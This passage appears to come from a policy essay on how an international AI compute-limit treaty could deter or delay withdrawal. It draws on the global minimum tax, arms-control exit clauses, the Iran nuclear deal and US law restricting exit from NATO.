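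Under a 15 percent minimum tax, a company that earns $100 million in a country where it pays 9 percent owes another $6 million, leaving aside various exemptions. The country where it earned the profit has the first right to collect that money. If that country declines, the parent company's home country can collect it. If both decline, a backstop rule lets the other participating countries divide the money according to how many of the company's employees and assets each one has. A government that stays out therefore gives up the revenue without lowering the company's tax bill.

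Switzerland, which had long attracted companies with low taxes, followed this logic. Its government proposed changing the constitution so that it could collect the money itself, and voters approved the change in 2023. Mason expected the same pressure to work on the US Congress, which had not adopted the tax. Janet Yellen, Joe Biden's treasury secretary, expected this too and said of the money going abroad, "It seems stupid", according to Accounting Today's *U.S. risks losing billions in taxes as Congress spurns global deal*.

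On his first day back in office, Donald Trump responded differently to the penalty by signing a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025). It declared that Biden's commitments had "no force or effect" in the United States unless Congress adopted them, and directed the Treasury to list possible countermeasures.

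On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to counter the backstop rule. It would have put an extra tax on American income earned by people and companies from countries using the rule, including EU members, Britain, Australia and South Korea. The rate would have started at 5 percent and risen by 5 points a year to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes* (2026).

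The other large economies conceded 37 days later, on 28 June, when a G7 (2025) statement accepted the idea of exempting American-owned groups from both the parent-country rule and the backstop. The statement called the removal of the retaliatory tax "crucial" to the deal, and Congress dropped that tax from the final law. On 5 January 2026, the wider group of 147 countries and territories agreed to the package. OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* presents the agreement as a landmark in cooperation, while the US Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* calls it a "historic victory in preserving U.S. sovereignty".

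The United States escaped the penalty before it had cost the country anything. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Can Fight, But There’s No Flight From Global Minimum Tax* (undated) reported that no country had yet charged a company under the backstop rule. A temporary exemption protecting American companies' earnings at home was about to expire, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Global Minimum Tax Carveout Expected to Apply in 2026* (2025). The tax's designers had worked out what a country would lose by staying outside, but they seem to have paid less attention to what the largest economy could threaten in return.

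There is a more charitable reading. The United States already had its own minimum taxes, so the other countries could argue that American companies would not go untaxed. The system also survived, and American companies operating in the EU still pay each member state's domestic minimum tax, as the European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider the outcome flawed but better than abandoning the tax.

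The exemption may still spread. *Countries Mull Extending Global Tax Carve-Out, EU Official Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reported that negotiators had not decided in October 2025 whether to reserve it for American companies. The final package opens it to companies from any country whose own taxes meet certain requirements, and EY (2026) says the members plan to assess the rules' effects by 2029. If several large countries qualify by then, the backstop will apply mainly to companies from countries that lack the bargaining power to win an exemption.

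Small states also held up the tax. The EU tried to adopt it through a law that needed every member's consent, and first Poland and then Hungary blocked it. Mason points out that neither country had the economic weight to resist the tax itself, but the voting rule gave each a veto, which both used to demand EU money that Brussels was withholding over rule-of-law concerns. An AI safety agreement that required unanimous consent before members could impose a penalty would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

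### Chips, markets and shared benefits

Proposals for AI borrow from both the ozone treaty and the tax. Scholefield and colleagues review three kinds of incentive: a joint research laboratory, a share of the benefits of AI for countries that do not lead in it, and trade limits. In one proposal, an international body would certify countries that enforce its safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones to keep their certificates. The reviewers think trade limits and benefit sharing are the most promising, and cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

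MIRI proposes both rewards and penalties. Members would get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and a discount on the cost of monitoring. Outsiders would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services. A state that left would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own clusters, and members could still act against it afterwards if it raced to build superintelligence.

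Denying chips would be a severe penalty for most countries because so few companies can make them. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three Korean and American companies supply most of a type of memory the chips need. A middle-sized country that left the agreement could not realistically replace this supply chain. As its existing chips wore out or became obsolete, it would fall further behind.

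The same penalty looks much weaker against the two states that matter most, the United States and China. The United States is home to several of the companies in the chip supply chain and has more influence over the rest than any other country. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have to cut off a country they all depend on for security. China already faces American restrictions on advanced chips, so the threat of losing access to them has less force. Offering China more chips could be a powerful reward, but China would keep the chips it had already received if it left the agreement.

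Remote access to a cluster would be a better reward than chips, because the host can cut it off. Yearly payments, subscriptions to a medical model and seats in a joint laboratory also stop when a member leaves, but the member keeps any hardware, trained staff or published research it has already received. If an agreement delivered its main benefits at the start, members would have less to lose later, when a new government might want to leave.

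Restricting access to markets has a different weakness, which is that it could hurt members more over time. A ban on AI services from outside would help members' own AI companies, much as the ozone treaty's import bans helped their chemical companies. But a state that left a compute limit might soon offer better models than anyone inside could. Hospitals, banks and software firms in member countries would then want those models, and the ban would cost their economies more every year. The ozone treaty's import bans became easier to live with because substitutes for the old chemicals were improving while the bans were in force.

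Retaliation is a further problem. The G7 countries gave up on taxing American-owned groups under the backstop rule when the House threatened an extra tax worth an estimated $116 billion over ten years. A president who had just left an AI safety agreement could make similar threats against any country that banned American models. China is probably the only member that could withstand them, since its limits on rare-earth exports helped bring Washington to a trade truce in 2025. But a trade war between the two leading AI powers would not bring the United States back under a compute limit, and it might make the two governments trust each other even less.

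Membership benefits and penalties would be most useful for attracting many members and preventing a smaller country from becoming a haven for banned training runs. The two leading states, the United States and China, would then have less reason to fear being overtaken by an outsider. Either would stay in, if at all, because it values the other's restraint and knows that leaving would end it. If the agreement is modeled as a repeated game, negotiators would gain more from quick detection, which shrinks the reward for cheating, than from promising a joint laboratory.

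### Would penalties strengthen the case for leaving?

Opponents could use any penalty as an argument against the agreement. In his memorandum, Trump complained that American companies might face retaliation if the United States did not "comply with foreign tax policy objectives". The designers of the backstop rule meant it to make refusal pointless, but the Congressional Research Service records that some critics saw it as a violation of American sovereignty. A candidate running against a compute limit could likewise tell voters that a foreign coalition would cut off their country's chips if they voted the wrong way.

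Supporters could answer that a penalty of this kind is an exercise of sovereignty. Every country decides what may enter its own market, and the EU already bars AI systems that break its AI Act, whoever made them. The US Treasury accepted this principle in its announcement, which recognised other countries' tax sovereignty over business within their borders. American companies are still subject to the minimum tax rule that lets each country tax activity on its own territory, but they are exempt from the rules that covered the rest of their groups' business. An import rule for AI services should therefore provoke less anger than a sanction aimed at what an American company does in Texas.

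Mason (2021), in *The Fine Print on the Global Tax Deal*, gives a broader reply with the adage "To retain tax sovereignty, a state must relinquish it." A government that cannot tax mobile companies alone regains some control by acting with others. Similarly, a government that wanted its AI companies to slow down might not dare to require it while a rival raced ahead. An agreement would let it do so. The argument should appeal to people who want AI limits but fear losing a race.

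Staying out can also constrain a state. Bloomberg Government's *US’ Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty* (2026) argues that the American exemption ties future Congresses to a narrow range of tax policies, because it depends on keeping rules much like the present ones. The argument is fair for the tax deal but probably too subtle to win an election. Rewards are easier to defend in public than penalties because losing a benefit sounds less like coercion than paying a fine, though a hostile politician could easily call the loss blackmail.

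The exemption contains one idea that might answer the objection directly, which is letting a country meet its commitment through its own law. Congress could set an American compute limit, an American agency could enforce it, and foreign inspectors would only check that the result matched what other members were doing. Somebody would still have to judge whether the American rules were strict enough, and in the tax case other governments made that judgement under threat from Washington. The judgement would be easier for a compute limit, because comparing two thresholds is much simpler than comparing two tax systems, provided inspectors can get into the data centres.

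## Which exit clauses slow a reversal, and how hard should leaving be?

Penalties would probably not keep the United States or China in an agreement to limit compute, but an exit clause could still delay their departure. A delay gives voters, courts and foreign partners time to change the outcome. But it holds up a government with a good reason to leave as much as one without.

### What treaties usually require

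The standard figures on exit clauses come from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). It found an exit clause in 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties, according to Helfer in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Human rights treaties almost always had one, but more than half of the security treaties did not. Clauses that required notice usually set a period of six or twelve months. Most of the treaties were between two countries, and Helfer suspects exit clauses are more common in agreements with more parties.

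Koremenos and Nau also found that notice periods tended to be longer where states had an incentive to cheat while others complied. Waiting periods, during which no state may give notice, tended to be longer where a government might later stop wanting what it had promised. A compute limit has both problems, so negotiators who followed this pattern would include both a notice period and a waiting period.

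### Minimum terms, notice periods and exit windows

A minimum term bars states from leaving during an agreement's first years. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) combines it with the notice period to measure the effective commitment period, which is how long a state would stay bound if it tried to leave the day after ratifying. This was four years for the first members of the Paris Agreement, which has a three-year minimum term and a one-year notice period.

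An ordinary minimum term protects an agreement only while it is new. It can delay withdrawal by a government elected just after the signing, as it did when Trump sought to leave the Paris Agreement in 2017, but that agreement's term had expired by the time he returned to office.

Some investment treaties avoid this problem by renewing automatically at the end of each term. Investment treaties are mostly between two countries and protect foreign investors from unfair treatment and seizure of their property. Huikuri and Shim coded 2,536 of them and found that the strictest allow a state to leave only during a set window. A government that misses the window is bound for another term. South Africa decided in 2012 not to renew its treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, but the treaty's calendar determined when it could leave.

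Exit windows prevent a leader who wants to leave from choosing the date. If a compute limit had one window every ten years, only 40 percent of four-year presidential terms would contain one, compared with 80 percent if there were a window every five years. But ten years is an extremely long time in AI, and opponents would know the date years ahead and could organise around it.

### "Extraordinary events"

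Arms control treaties often allow withdrawal only for a serious reason. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and New START (the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons) all say, in almost the same words, that a party may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. An election would not qualify, but the word "decides" leaves that judgement to the government that wants to leave.

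George W. Bush used this clause on 13 December 2001 to leave the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Bush said the treaty prevented the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and rogue states. Russia disagreed but could not block the withdrawal, which took effect six months later.

North Korea has invoked the NPT's withdrawal clause twice. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and needed only the one remaining day. Many governments still do not accept that it has left. Trump's 2025 order on the World Health Organization raised a similar question about whether a notice that Biden had cancelled could be resumed. Drafters of an AI safety agreement could settle this with one sentence requiring a government that stops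 a withdrawal to give a full new notice period if it later decides to leave.

An "extraordinary events" clause is therefore a weak barrier, but it requires a government to give a reason related to the treaty's subject. A president withdrawing from a treaty limiting compute would have to cite something about AI, which scientists, inspectors and political opponents could dispute. Most treaties do not require such a reason. Helfer writes that the typical notice of withdrawal is a two- or three-paragraph letter that gives the date of departure.

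### Agreements that run out

In Koremenos (2016), *(Re)discovering the continent*, the typical agreement in a random sample has a finite duration, as do more than 80 percent of economic agreements. A hostile government can end a fixed-term agreement by declining to renew it, but to end a permanent treaty it must give notice and defend its decision.

New START nearly ended this way. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the United States and Russia could agree to extend it by up to five more. The first Trump administration left office without agreeing to an extension. Biden became president on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty would expire, and the two governments completed the extension with two days left. If the treaty had taken effect three weeks earlier, it would have expired while Trump was still president. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 without withdrawing,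 and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The NPT had a better renewal rule. Its first term was 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could decide to continue it, so no single government could end it by refusing to agree. In 1995 the parties made it permanent. A fixed term can therefore work as a trial period if one opponent cannot veto the renewal.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, was to last until at least 31 December 1936, and any party that wanted it to end then had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. By then the treaty's opponents in the navy had prevailed in Tokyo, but Japan remained formally bound for two more years. Finke regards the treaty as relatively successful, but notes that several parties violated its spirit or its terms.

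Japan's notice of termination ended the Washington Naval Treaty for all five members. The other four did not have to keep to the limits while Japan built freely, but they lost the agreement because one government changed its mind.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice period | How it ended, or what tested it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until 31 December 1936 | Two years | Japan's notice ended it for all parties on 31 December 1936 |
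| NPT, 1968 | 25 years at first, permanent since 1995 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left on 13 June 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | It expired on 5 February 2026 |

### Temporary escape and duties that survive exit

An escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend some of its obligations without leaving the agreement. The world trade rules in force from 1947 to 1994 had one that allowed a country to raise trade barriers if a surge of imports was seriously harming its producers. According to Helfer, governments used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They were supposed to compensate the countries they harmed or accept retaliation, but they did so less and less over time.

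Escape clauses can keep a government in an agreement when it faces domestic pressure, because they let it give voters some relief without withdrawing. But while a country can remove a temporary tariff, a model trained during a temporary exemption from a compute limit would still exist after the exemption ended. Escape clauses would therefore suit reporting duties or restrictions on research staff better than compute limits.

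A survival clause keeps some treaty duties binding after a state has left. Helfer (2019) explains in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that without one, a state has no further duties to perform from the day its withdrawal takes effect. Survival clauses in investment treaties commonly protect existing investments for another ten to twenty years, with twenty in the Energy Charter Treaty.

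Survival clauses work in investment treaties because the protected companies can bring claims against the government themselves. A compute limit would create no comparable group of claimants. Its survival clause could instead apply to equipment, so that chips a state obtained as a member stayed under inspection or went back to the supplier. A hostile government could turn the inspectors away, but it would be openly breaking its obligations instead of using a legal right to leave.

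### Two proposals for AI

Finke proposes that a compute limit should last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening it. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Finke wants members to be free to respond before it is finished, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. This notice period would be shorter than in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements for which Koremenos and Nau had data. If no outsider had a realistic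 chance of competing, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much stricter. It has unlimited duration and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. It uses the familiar "extraordinary events" wording, but a departing state would also have to show that it could no longer build dangerous AI. The state would hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to develop superintelligence, members could still sabotage or attack the project.

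The draft defines a large cluster as anything above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An American president who followed these rules would have to dismantle nearly all of the country's AI data centres before leaving. A government that wanted to leave to build better AI would not do that. Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find earlier treaties with such terms, and acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. In practice, the rule would mainly identify as a threat any state that kept its chips, and give the other members a legal argument for acting against it.

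Scher and colleagues also mention stronger methods. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. These methods would work against a hostile government because they would not depend on its cooperation. But they would also help anyone campaigning on sovereignty, who could truthfully tell American voters that Beijing had the power to turn off their data centres.

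### The election arithmetic

If a government gives notice at a random point in a four-year election cycle, the chance that an election falls within a notice period of *n* months is *n*/48. This is about 8 percent for Finke's four months and 25 percent for the draft agreement's twelve.

These figures are too generous, because a new leader also has to take office before the notice runs out. In the United States this takes about two and a half months after the vote. The chance that both the election and the inauguration fall within the notice period is (*n* − 2.5)/48, or about 3 percent for four months and 20 percent for twelve. If only half of those elections were won by an opponent of withdrawal, the chances of a reversal would fall to about 2 percent and 10 percent. (This leaves out the rare case of a president who gives notice after losing an election.)

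A leader determined to withdraw can give notice on the first day in office, 48 months before the next inauguration. Any notice period shorter than that is then certain to end before the inauguration. Trump ordered the 2025 withdrawals from the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office.

A twelve-month notice period still helps, because not every leader gives notice at the start of a term. Trump's first attempt to leave the World Health Organization and Hungary's attempt to leave the International Criminal Court both came late enough in a term for an election to reverse them. A long notice period protects an agreement much better against a withdrawal prompted by a mid-term quarrel than against one promised in a campaign.

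Notice periods also give voters a chance to cancel an exit only where elections are competitive. A notice period could help China by giving American voters that chance before an American exit. If China gave notice, the United States would gain only time for diplomacy and preparation, because Chinese voters could not cancel the exit.

### When a rival is racing ahead

A long notice period could trap a state that has a good reason to leave. If a member gave the required twelve months' notice when an outsider began building a data centre, and construction took four months, the outsider could train freely for eight months before the member could leave. That is longer than the seven-month lead that Finke estimates American models have over Chinese ones.

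The danger is smaller when the rival is a member. If the rival seriously violates the agreement, the others may be able to suspend their obligations at once under the law of treaties. If it gives notice of withdrawal, they can give notice the next day and leave one day after it does. Drafters could remove that gap by letting every member leave on the same date as the first. This would be milder than the Washington Naval Treaty's rule, because the remaining states could keep the agreement going.

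Long notice periods cause the most difficulty when a non-member builds above the limit, because it has made no promise that it could break. Members could respond without leaving if the agreement raised the limit for all of them once there was good evidence that this was happening. Ordinary withdrawal could then require a year or more of notice, because the emergency that justified Finke's four months would have its own procedure. The evidence could be weak, however, because inspectors have no right to enter a non-member's data centres and would have to rely on satellite images, chip sales and the members' intelligence agencies. A government looking for an excuse to race could also exaggerate what it had found.

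### The case for easy exit

States might join an agreement more readily if they know they can leave. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy against a deal that turns out badly, and argues that such clauses should attract more members and let them make more ambitious promises.

The evidence for this is mixed. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements. About 34 percent required exactly twelve months' notice, and only 2 percent, or about a dozen agreements, required more. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a state would sign were about ten times higher for agreements with the longest notice than for those with twelve months, and lower for those with less than twelve months. The insurance argument implies the opposite, but Peacock and colleagues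 had expected this result because long notice also reassures each state that the others will not suddenly leave. However, the number of agreements with the longest notice is small, and in the decade before 2004 such notice was associated with fewer signatures.

Flexibility within an agreement had a clearer effect on signing. Peacock and colleagues rated each agreement from 0 to 3 on whether it allowed reservations, exceptions and later changes, and each additional point roughly doubled the odds of signing. States considering a compute limit may likewise care more about being able to adjust its terms than about how quickly they can leave.

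The democratic argument for easy exit applies however many states join. A compute limit would affect jobs, medicine and national defence for years, and today's voters cannot know what later voters will want. Huikuri and Shim argue that democracies worry about this when they negotiate investment treaties. Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power both led to expensive disputes with foreign investors. By this democratic argument, a government elected on a promise to leave should be able to do so during its term. A clause designed to delay exit beyond that term would confirm the populist complaint that elites have removed a decision from voters' control.

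Huikuri and Shim also found that democracies compromise on this principle when they distrust the other side. Among treaties in which a democracy exported the capital, the commitment was longer when the recipient was less democratic. American negotiators would face the same dilemma with China. They would want China bound for a long time and the United States free to leave, but the same clause would apply to both.

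Easy exit also protects countries if the science behind an agreement proves wrong. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some widely used models of 2025 had already passed. They set the limit cautiously low because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. If the right figure turned out to be a hundred times higher, the ban would block useful models without improving safety. Their draft provides for a review every three years, but amendments need the consensus of a council that would begin with only the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep an outdated article in place, and the other's only remedy would be to leave.

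### The case against it

If leaving is easy, governments can threaten to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Helfer adds that members who expect their partners to quit will invest less in complying. Under a compute limit, companies might keep their research teams and building plans ready for when the agreement ends, which would make ending it more attractive. In the repeated game between two states, a high enough chance that one will leave can end cooperation even while both still want to cooperate.

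The democratic argument is also weaker for AI than for most policies because leaving may be harder to reverse than staying. Voters who keep a compute limit for four years can still leave later, although they will have lost whatever better AI would have provided, which for some patients could be a life-saving treatment. If they leave instead, rejoining four years later might be too late, because several countries might already have built systems nobody can control or remove. Delaying an exit protects the choices of later voters if that danger is real, but otherwise only takes choices away from present ones. People who disagree about exit clauses are therefore partly disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, which better drafting cannot settle.

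If exit clauses are very strict, a government that cannot leave legally may stay and stop complying. Finke expects this to become more likely as an agreement leaves its members less freedom, especially if they have no technical means of stopping one another. Open withdrawal, unlike secret training, at least warns the other members and gives them a date to prepare for.

A notice period of about a year seems a reasonable compromise if the agreement has a separate procedure for outsiders. It is one of the two most common lengths, and it guards against some badly timed withdrawals while still letting a government leave within its term. To protect further against a newly elected opponent, drafters could bar withdrawal for the first few years, when inspectors would still be proving that the system works.

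### Relaxation conditions as a compromise

Relaxation conditions let opponents of a compute limit demand something other than withdrawal. A candidate could promise to get the limit raised, and a government that believed the science had changed could argue that members had met the conditions. Finke grades several possible conditions on four qualities. In this table, "accuracy" means how well the condition tracks the real risk, and "sovereignty" means how much freedom it leaves members.

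| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Members create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations make enough progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

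Progress in safety and preparation is the most accurate condition for loosening the limit, but it is difficult to define. Finke describes an experiment in which Zou and colleagues paid people to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours of testing, nobody had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Members who relied on the first result would have loosened the limit too soon. Companies would also have billions of dollars at stake in passing whatever test the members chose, whether or not it measured safety well.

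Someone who wanted to keep the limit could defeat the condition that no serious incidents occur by causing one. The condition could also reward members for the wrong thing, because a few years without incidents on older models are little evidence that much more powerful ones are safe.

Someone must also decide whether members have met a condition. If an expert council decides, members may see it as an outside body with power over their economies, which would revive the sovereignty objection. If governments decide together, each can block a change. The 2025 statement on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues cite would require both broad scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifted a ban. Requiring public support answers part of the democratic objection, but an international agreement would have to specify which countries' publics count and how to measure their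 support.

Finke postpones choosing the conditions, on the grounds that members will know more after a few years under the limit. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but its future then depends on a single negotiation at the end of year five. Every five-year period contains at least one American presidential inauguration, and about a quarter contain two. Unless voters re-elected the president who signed the agreement, a different one would be in office when it came up for renewal. A hostile president could get out without giving notice by rejecting every proposed condition and any extension.

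A different default would make this harder. If the members could not agree by the end of year five, the limit could rise by a fixed amount while the rest of the agreement, including inspections, continued. A government that only wanted a higher limit would still gain by refusing to compromise, but one that wanted no limit would have to withdraw openly, give its reasons and wait out the notice period.

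## Can domestic law and domestic supporters keep a state in?

An exit clause can require a hostile government to give notice and wait, but only domestic law can require it to get approval before leaving. Latvia's president could send the law on leaving the Istanbul Convention back to parliament, whereas American presidents have usually left agreements by sending a letter. Domestic law can also keep an agreement's rules in force after a country leaves, and companies that profit from those rules may fight to preserve them.

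### Four ways for the United States to make a promise

American lawyers use the word "treaty" only for an agreement that two thirds of the voting senators have approved. A congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in each house, and Congress can vote before or after the negotiations. Presidents can make a sole executive agreement without Congress, but only on matters within their own powers, such as command of the armed forces. All three are equally binding under international law. A political commitment creates no legal obligation, and a president can make one alone.

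| Form | Needed to make it | Needed to end it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate-approved treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | In practice the president alone, unless Congress has forbidden it | UN climate convention, 1992 |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each house | Usually the president alone, though only Congress can repeal the law that carries it out | North American Free Trade Agreement, 1993 |
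| Executive agreement | The president alone | The president alone | The 1981 deal that freed American hostages in Iran |
| Political commitment | The president alone | The president alone, with no notice period | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

The legal forms of agreement differ much more in how hard they are to make than in how hard they are to end. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), presidents and Congress usually shared that decision in the 19th century. A president first ended treaty commitments alone in 1899, and this became normal over the 20th century. Trump's January 2026 order to leave 66 international bodies included the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved. A president could likewise withdraw the United States alone from a treaty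 limiting AI compute, even if joining it had required the votes of 67 senators.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium and accept inspections, and the United States and other powers agreed to lift many of their sanctions. Barack Obama made the deal as a political commitment because the Senate would not have approved it as a treaty. In March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". In September, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution against the deal, but they needed 60 to overcome a filibuster, so it survived with the support of only 42.

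Congress had never repealed its sanctions on Iran but let presidents waive them for a few months at a time, so the United States kept its side of the nuclear deal largely by renewing the waivers. Trump renewed them for about a year, then announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would withdraw, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The Congressional Research Service (2018) concluded that past practice supported a president's power to withdraw from such a deal unilaterally, and that the power to waive the sanctions included the power to reimpose them.

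The deal therefore needed a new decision every few months from a president who wanted to end it. A compute limit that rested on presidential orders would be similarly weak. If a statute instead banned training above the limit, a hostile president would have to persuade Congress to repeal it or openly decline to enforce it.

Iran kept to the nuclear deal's limits for about a year after the United States left, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent. Joe Biden wanted to restore the deal, but Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, and Biden could not give one. The United States had been able to rejoin the Paris Agreement easily because the other members had stayed, but it could not return to the nuclear deal without Iran's agreement.

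The Yale Law Journal article *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that Congress should take part even in leaving political agreements such as this one. That rule might have saved the deal. The 42 senators who protected it in 2015 were far too few to approve a treaty, but a similar number could have used the same tactic to block a bill to withdraw.

### A law against leaving NATO

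Congress first barred a president from leaving a treaty in December 2023. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* prohibits the president from suspending or ending American membership unless two thirds of the Senate approves or Congress passes an act allowing it. Its sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who later became Trump's secretary of state.

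Nobody has tested the law in court. On 1 April 2026 Trump threatened to leave NATO because its European members would not send ships to the Strait of Hormuz (Zengerle 2026, Reuters). The United States was still a member that autumn, but this doesn't show that the law deterred him, because he may only have been putting pressure on the Europeans.

The constitutional dispute is about whether Congress can restrict the power to leave treaties, which presidents have long used. In 2020 Trump ignored a law requiring 120 days' notice to Congress before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights. The Department of Justice then declared for the first time that only the president had the power to leave treaties. Support for the opposing view comes from a 1952 Supreme Court case, in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when used against the will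 of Congress. Jackson wrote this in a separate opinion, but courts have since adopted his test. In 1979 the Court declined to decide whether Jimmy Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own, but Congress had passed no law against leaving that treaty.

It is also unclear who could sue. An American court will hear a case only from someone with a concrete injury of their own. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) summarises a meeting at which lawyers and scholars looked for suitable plaintiffs. They suggested Americans who work for NATO, of whom there may be fewer than 100, and a university and a city in Virginia that appear to have NATO contracts. Large defence companies would have a clear injury but would be reluctant to sue the government that buys their weapons.

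Congress would be a more natural plaintiff. An early version of the law required Congress to go to court, but lawmakers dropped that clause to get the rest passed. *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*, a paper from the Polish institute PISM, argues that such a deletion left the protection incomplete.

Congress could attach a similar ban to the law approving a compute limit. That would be the best moment, because the agreement's supporters would have a majority and the president who negotiated it would probably sign. The drafters could also create potential plaintiffs. If the treaty's inspectorate hired American staff and signed contracts with American universities, the staff and universities would have something to lose if the United States left.

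An American court ruling that an exit from a compute limit was unlawful might also give other members grounds to refuse to recognise it. According to Brookings, the WHO has maintained that the United States never validly left, because American law made payment of its dues a condition of leaving. But the WHO's position has not brought back American money or staff.

A ban on leaving would do even less about a president who stayed in NATO but obstructed it. One participant in the Brookings meeting reported that allied governments worry less about a formal exit than about Washington leaving posts unfilled and blocking decisions. The NATO Shield Act, a bipartisan bill from September 2026, would strengthen the protection against withdrawal by making any withdrawal lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it, according to Raufoglu (2026), *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push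 ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*. A law requiring a president to fill a post with someone who believed in the alliance would be much harder to write.

### Two court rulings in 2017

Courts in South Africa and Britain required parliamentary approval for leaving a treaty, even though no statute expressly forbade governments to leave without it. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that parliament had to approve South Africa's exit from the International Criminal Court because it had approved joining. The government cancelled its notice to leave and introduced a bill to authorize the exit, but the bill never passed and the government eventually dropped the plan. The governing party had a comfortable majority, so the ruling may have kept South Africa in mainly by making the government spend time on an exit it did not want very much.

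Britain's Supreme Court ruled in January 2017 that ministers could not give notice to leave the European Union without an act of Parliament. Parliament passed one in less than two months, and the main Commons vote was 498 to 114. Most members had opposed Brexit before the 2016 referendum, but few wanted to defy the result. A legislature is therefore unlikely to block an exit that voters have just approved in a referendum.

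The British judges based their ruling on the rights that EU membership had given people under domestic law. Ministers can usually withdraw from treaties without Parliament's approval, but they cannot use that power to remove rights that Parliament has granted. The ruling would not stop them from withdrawing from a treaty that had not changed domestic law. Passing laws to carry out an AI safety agreement could therefore make the agreement harder to leave as well as easier to enforce.

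### Laws that outlive membership

Leaving a treaty does not automatically repeal the domestic laws that implement it. When Britain left the EU, it kept thousands of European rules as British law to avoid gaps. In 2022 the government proposed to let nearly all of them expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to save them. Businesses, unions and environmental groups objected, and ministers settled for revoking about 600. Many of the rules on products and working conditions thus stayed in force through a referendum, a change of prime minister and the exit.

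A compute limit written into American law could survive in the same way. Repealing it would take both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and 41 senators could usually block a repeal. A president who lacked the votes could still weaken the law by cutting the responsible agency's staff, loosening its regulations or declining to prosecute.

However, even supporters of a limit may not want it to stay in force after an exit. If the agreement collapsed, the law would hold back American companies while Chinese ones trained freely. Congress would probably demand a clause ending the domestic limit when the treaty ended, which would remove most of the protection. One compromise would be to keep the limit in force for a year after an exit unless Congress voted to lift it sooner. This would stop a president from freeing American companies just by giving notice of withdrawal, but Congress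 could still respond to a real threat.

### How refrigerant makers came to support a treaty

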